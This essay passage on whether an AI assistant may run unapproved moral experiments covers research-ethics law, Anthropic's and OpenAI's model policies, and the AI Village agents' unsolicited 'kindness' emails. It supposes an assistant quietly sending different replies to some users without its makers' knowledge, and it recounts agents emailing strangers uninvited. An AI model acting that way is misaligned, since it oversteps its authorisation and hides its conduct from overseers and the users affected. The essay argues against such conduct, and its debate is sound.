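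Even if the Commission wins, users in an ordinary product test will gain little, because the duties it relies on concern very large-scale dangers. A few thousand bad answers about leases would not normally count as one.

### Why American rules miss most company tests

In the United States, a regulation called the Common Rule made the principles of the Belmont Report binding for research that a participating federal agency conducts or pays for. It usually requires informed consent and approval by an ethics board. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices. A company that tests chatbot replies with its own money normally doesn't have to follow either set of rules. Facebook could therefore run its news-feed experiment without an outside review. Cornell's ethics board decided that its approval wasn't needed, because Facebook had run the experiment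 and Cornell's researcher had seen only the results.

The Common Rule also defines research as work designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", so a company that only wants to improve its own product can say that it isn't doing research. Perversely, a company that publishes its findings looks more like a researcher than one that keeps them secret, even though Popper and Hänni's case for encouraging moral experiments depends on others being able to learn from them.

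A 2002 Maryland law extends the federal protections to all research on people in the state, whoever funds it. In 2014, the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Facebook and the dating site OkCupid had broken this law.

The best-known attempt to change federal law is the DETOUR Act, a bill that Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced in 2019 and supporters reintroduced in 2021 and 2023. It would have barred online services with more than 100 million monthly users from sorting people into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without their informed consent, and required those services to have an independent board review such research. Congress passed none of the three versions.

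The bill would plausibly have covered a trial of frank replies, which is a point in its favour. But it might also have covered many harmless tests of wording, because its coverage depended on the company's size rather than on how much a bad result could harm the user.

American regulators can still act after something goes wrong. Bot Mutiny cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. That may deter careless companies, but in both Europe and America a company can run most chatbot tests without asking anyone outside it for permission first.

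### Changing one's mind and changing one's conduct

If a company can authorise its own tests, it might pass that authority on to its AI system. Suppose the café assistant's makers have told it to be reassuring, and after many conversations it concludes that reassurance is wrong when the figures are this bad. Without experimenting on anyone, it could keep that conclusion to itself, tell its makers, or refuse to reassure the woman and explain why. It could also run a moral experiment that nobody approved, by quietly sending frank replies to one user in a hundred to see whether it is right.

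Anthropic draws a similar line in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. It wants Claude to treat moral questions with the rigour and humility suited to open factual ones, and to divide its confidence between different views. Claude may reach unusual conclusions when it reasons about ethics, but Anthropic wants it to keep "a very strong default toward acting in conventional, expected ways". If Claude's reasoning leads to a conclusion that clashes badly with values most people share, Claude should suspect the reasoning, however convincing each step looks.

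Claude may still object openly or decline to take part, as a conscientious objector, but it may not deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it. For now, Anthropic also wants it to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because the company doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The 2025 versions allow a model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and from the document itself. It must not make itself an "enforcer of laws or morality", or try to benefit humanity directly unless someone has told it to. It should generally present the main positions on disputed moral questions fairly, but say plainly that something like slavery is wrong. In longer tasks, it should agree with the user on how far it may go and which side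 effects are acceptable.

Both companies would therefore forbid the secret trial. They differ more over what the assistant should do about its new belief. Anthropic wants its model to have its own ethical views but mostly not to act on them independently, while OpenAI would prefer its model to have no moral aims beyond its instructions. Anthropic has also settled part of the café question by argument. Under its constitution, Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", which all but rules out a kind reply that omits the rent.

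### Unwanted kindness

AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives a group of AI agents their own computers and email accounts and lets the public watch what they do. On Christmas Day 2025, the agents' goal was to perform random acts of kindness. The organisers had chosen the goal, but the agents decided which acts were kind and who should receive them.

The agents began emailing praise to well-known programmers. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025), the developer Simon Willison traced what happened. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found Rob Pike's email address in the public record of a code change he had made, and sent him a message of thanks. Pike, who co-created the programming language Go, was furious and said so in public. Other recipients included Guido van Rossum, who created Python.

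Adam Binksmith, who helps run the project, replied that the organisers had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email. He thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time, but said the reaction had been worse than the organisers expected and accepted that they should probably have made the change earlier. They had already had a warning that autumn when, over two weeks, agents in the village sent charities and games journalists about 300 emails, most of which contained errors or made-up information.

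The harm was slight, and one incident can't show how often agents misjudge people, but in this case people did the moral learning, not the agents. The agents had a value that almost everyone shares but misjudged what it required, since thanks from a machine that feels no gratitude can seem more like an insult. They hadn't asked any recipients whether they wanted to hear from an AI. People worked out the mistake because Pike complained loudly, and they then changed the rule. A less prominent recipient would probably have deleted the email, and the agents might have gone on counting it as a kindness.

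### One mistake, many copies

The danger is greater when the agent is a widely used AI assistant, because its copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 human advisers independently has a 10 per cent chance of talking himself into a bad moral idea. About 100 of them will do so, and the other 900 can object. If a model with 1,000 copies that all reason alike has the same 10 per cent chance, then usually no copy will go wrong, but one time in ten they all will, leaving no copy to object. The average number of mistakes is the same, but people are much better placed to catch them among the human advisers. Real copies don't agree perfectly, because they see different conversations, but Anthropic's constitution lists this kind of correlation among the reasons for Claude to be cautious.

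Accountability is a second problem. Someone who gets bad advice from an accountant can sue him or complain to his professional body, and the accountant may lose his licence. An AI assistant has no money or licence to lose. Its maker can and should pay compensation, but that makes the maker responsible for an experiment it didn't know about. The people affected also have nobody to ask about the reasons for the experiment except the assistant that decided to run it.

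That system would also judge its own results, so its review might repeat the mistake behind its replies. A human pioneer has this weakness too, but she usually has neighbours who think differently.

### The cost of waiting

But obedience can also do harm. Suppose the assistant is right that its usual reply does serious damage to one user in 10,000, and it has a million such conversations a day. Following its instructions then harms 100 people a day, and if it tells its makers and they take 90 days to decide, 9,000 people will be harmed in the meantime. A human employee might well refuse to go on, and many people would admire her. A rule against acting on one's own moral judgement has protected some terrible practices, and a system that answers hundreds of millions of people could keep one going more efficiently than any bureaucracy.

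Anthropic concedes in its constitution that an AI that never goes against human oversight won't do so even when it would be right to. The company accepts this because people can't yet check an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to tell when it would be right. It expects to give Claude more independence as trust grows.

How much humans should let AI decide became a public dispute in November 2026. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and distinguished an AI that governs society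 from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

The café assistant is hard to place on either side of that distinction because the same reply would do two things. It would advise one woman about a lease, which is a task, and it would reflect a choice about how frank to be with everyone who asks, which is more like setting a public policy.

The harm from waiting depends on how quickly people respond, which also weakens the argument for acting alone. If the makers decided within three days, waiting would harm 300 people instead of 9,000, so acting alone would spare at most 300. If the assistant were wrong, its new replies could do just as much damage for longer, since nobody would know to look for it. Refusing is usually safer than experimenting in secret, because the user can see the refusal and ask someone else.

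So the assistant should be free to revise its view of frankness, tell its makers, decline to mislead the woman and propose a trial, but somebody who can be held responsible should decide whether the trial goes ahead. In return, the company should answer the assistant's objections promptly. It could set a deadline of a few days, let an outside reviewer see every objection, and publish what it did about them.
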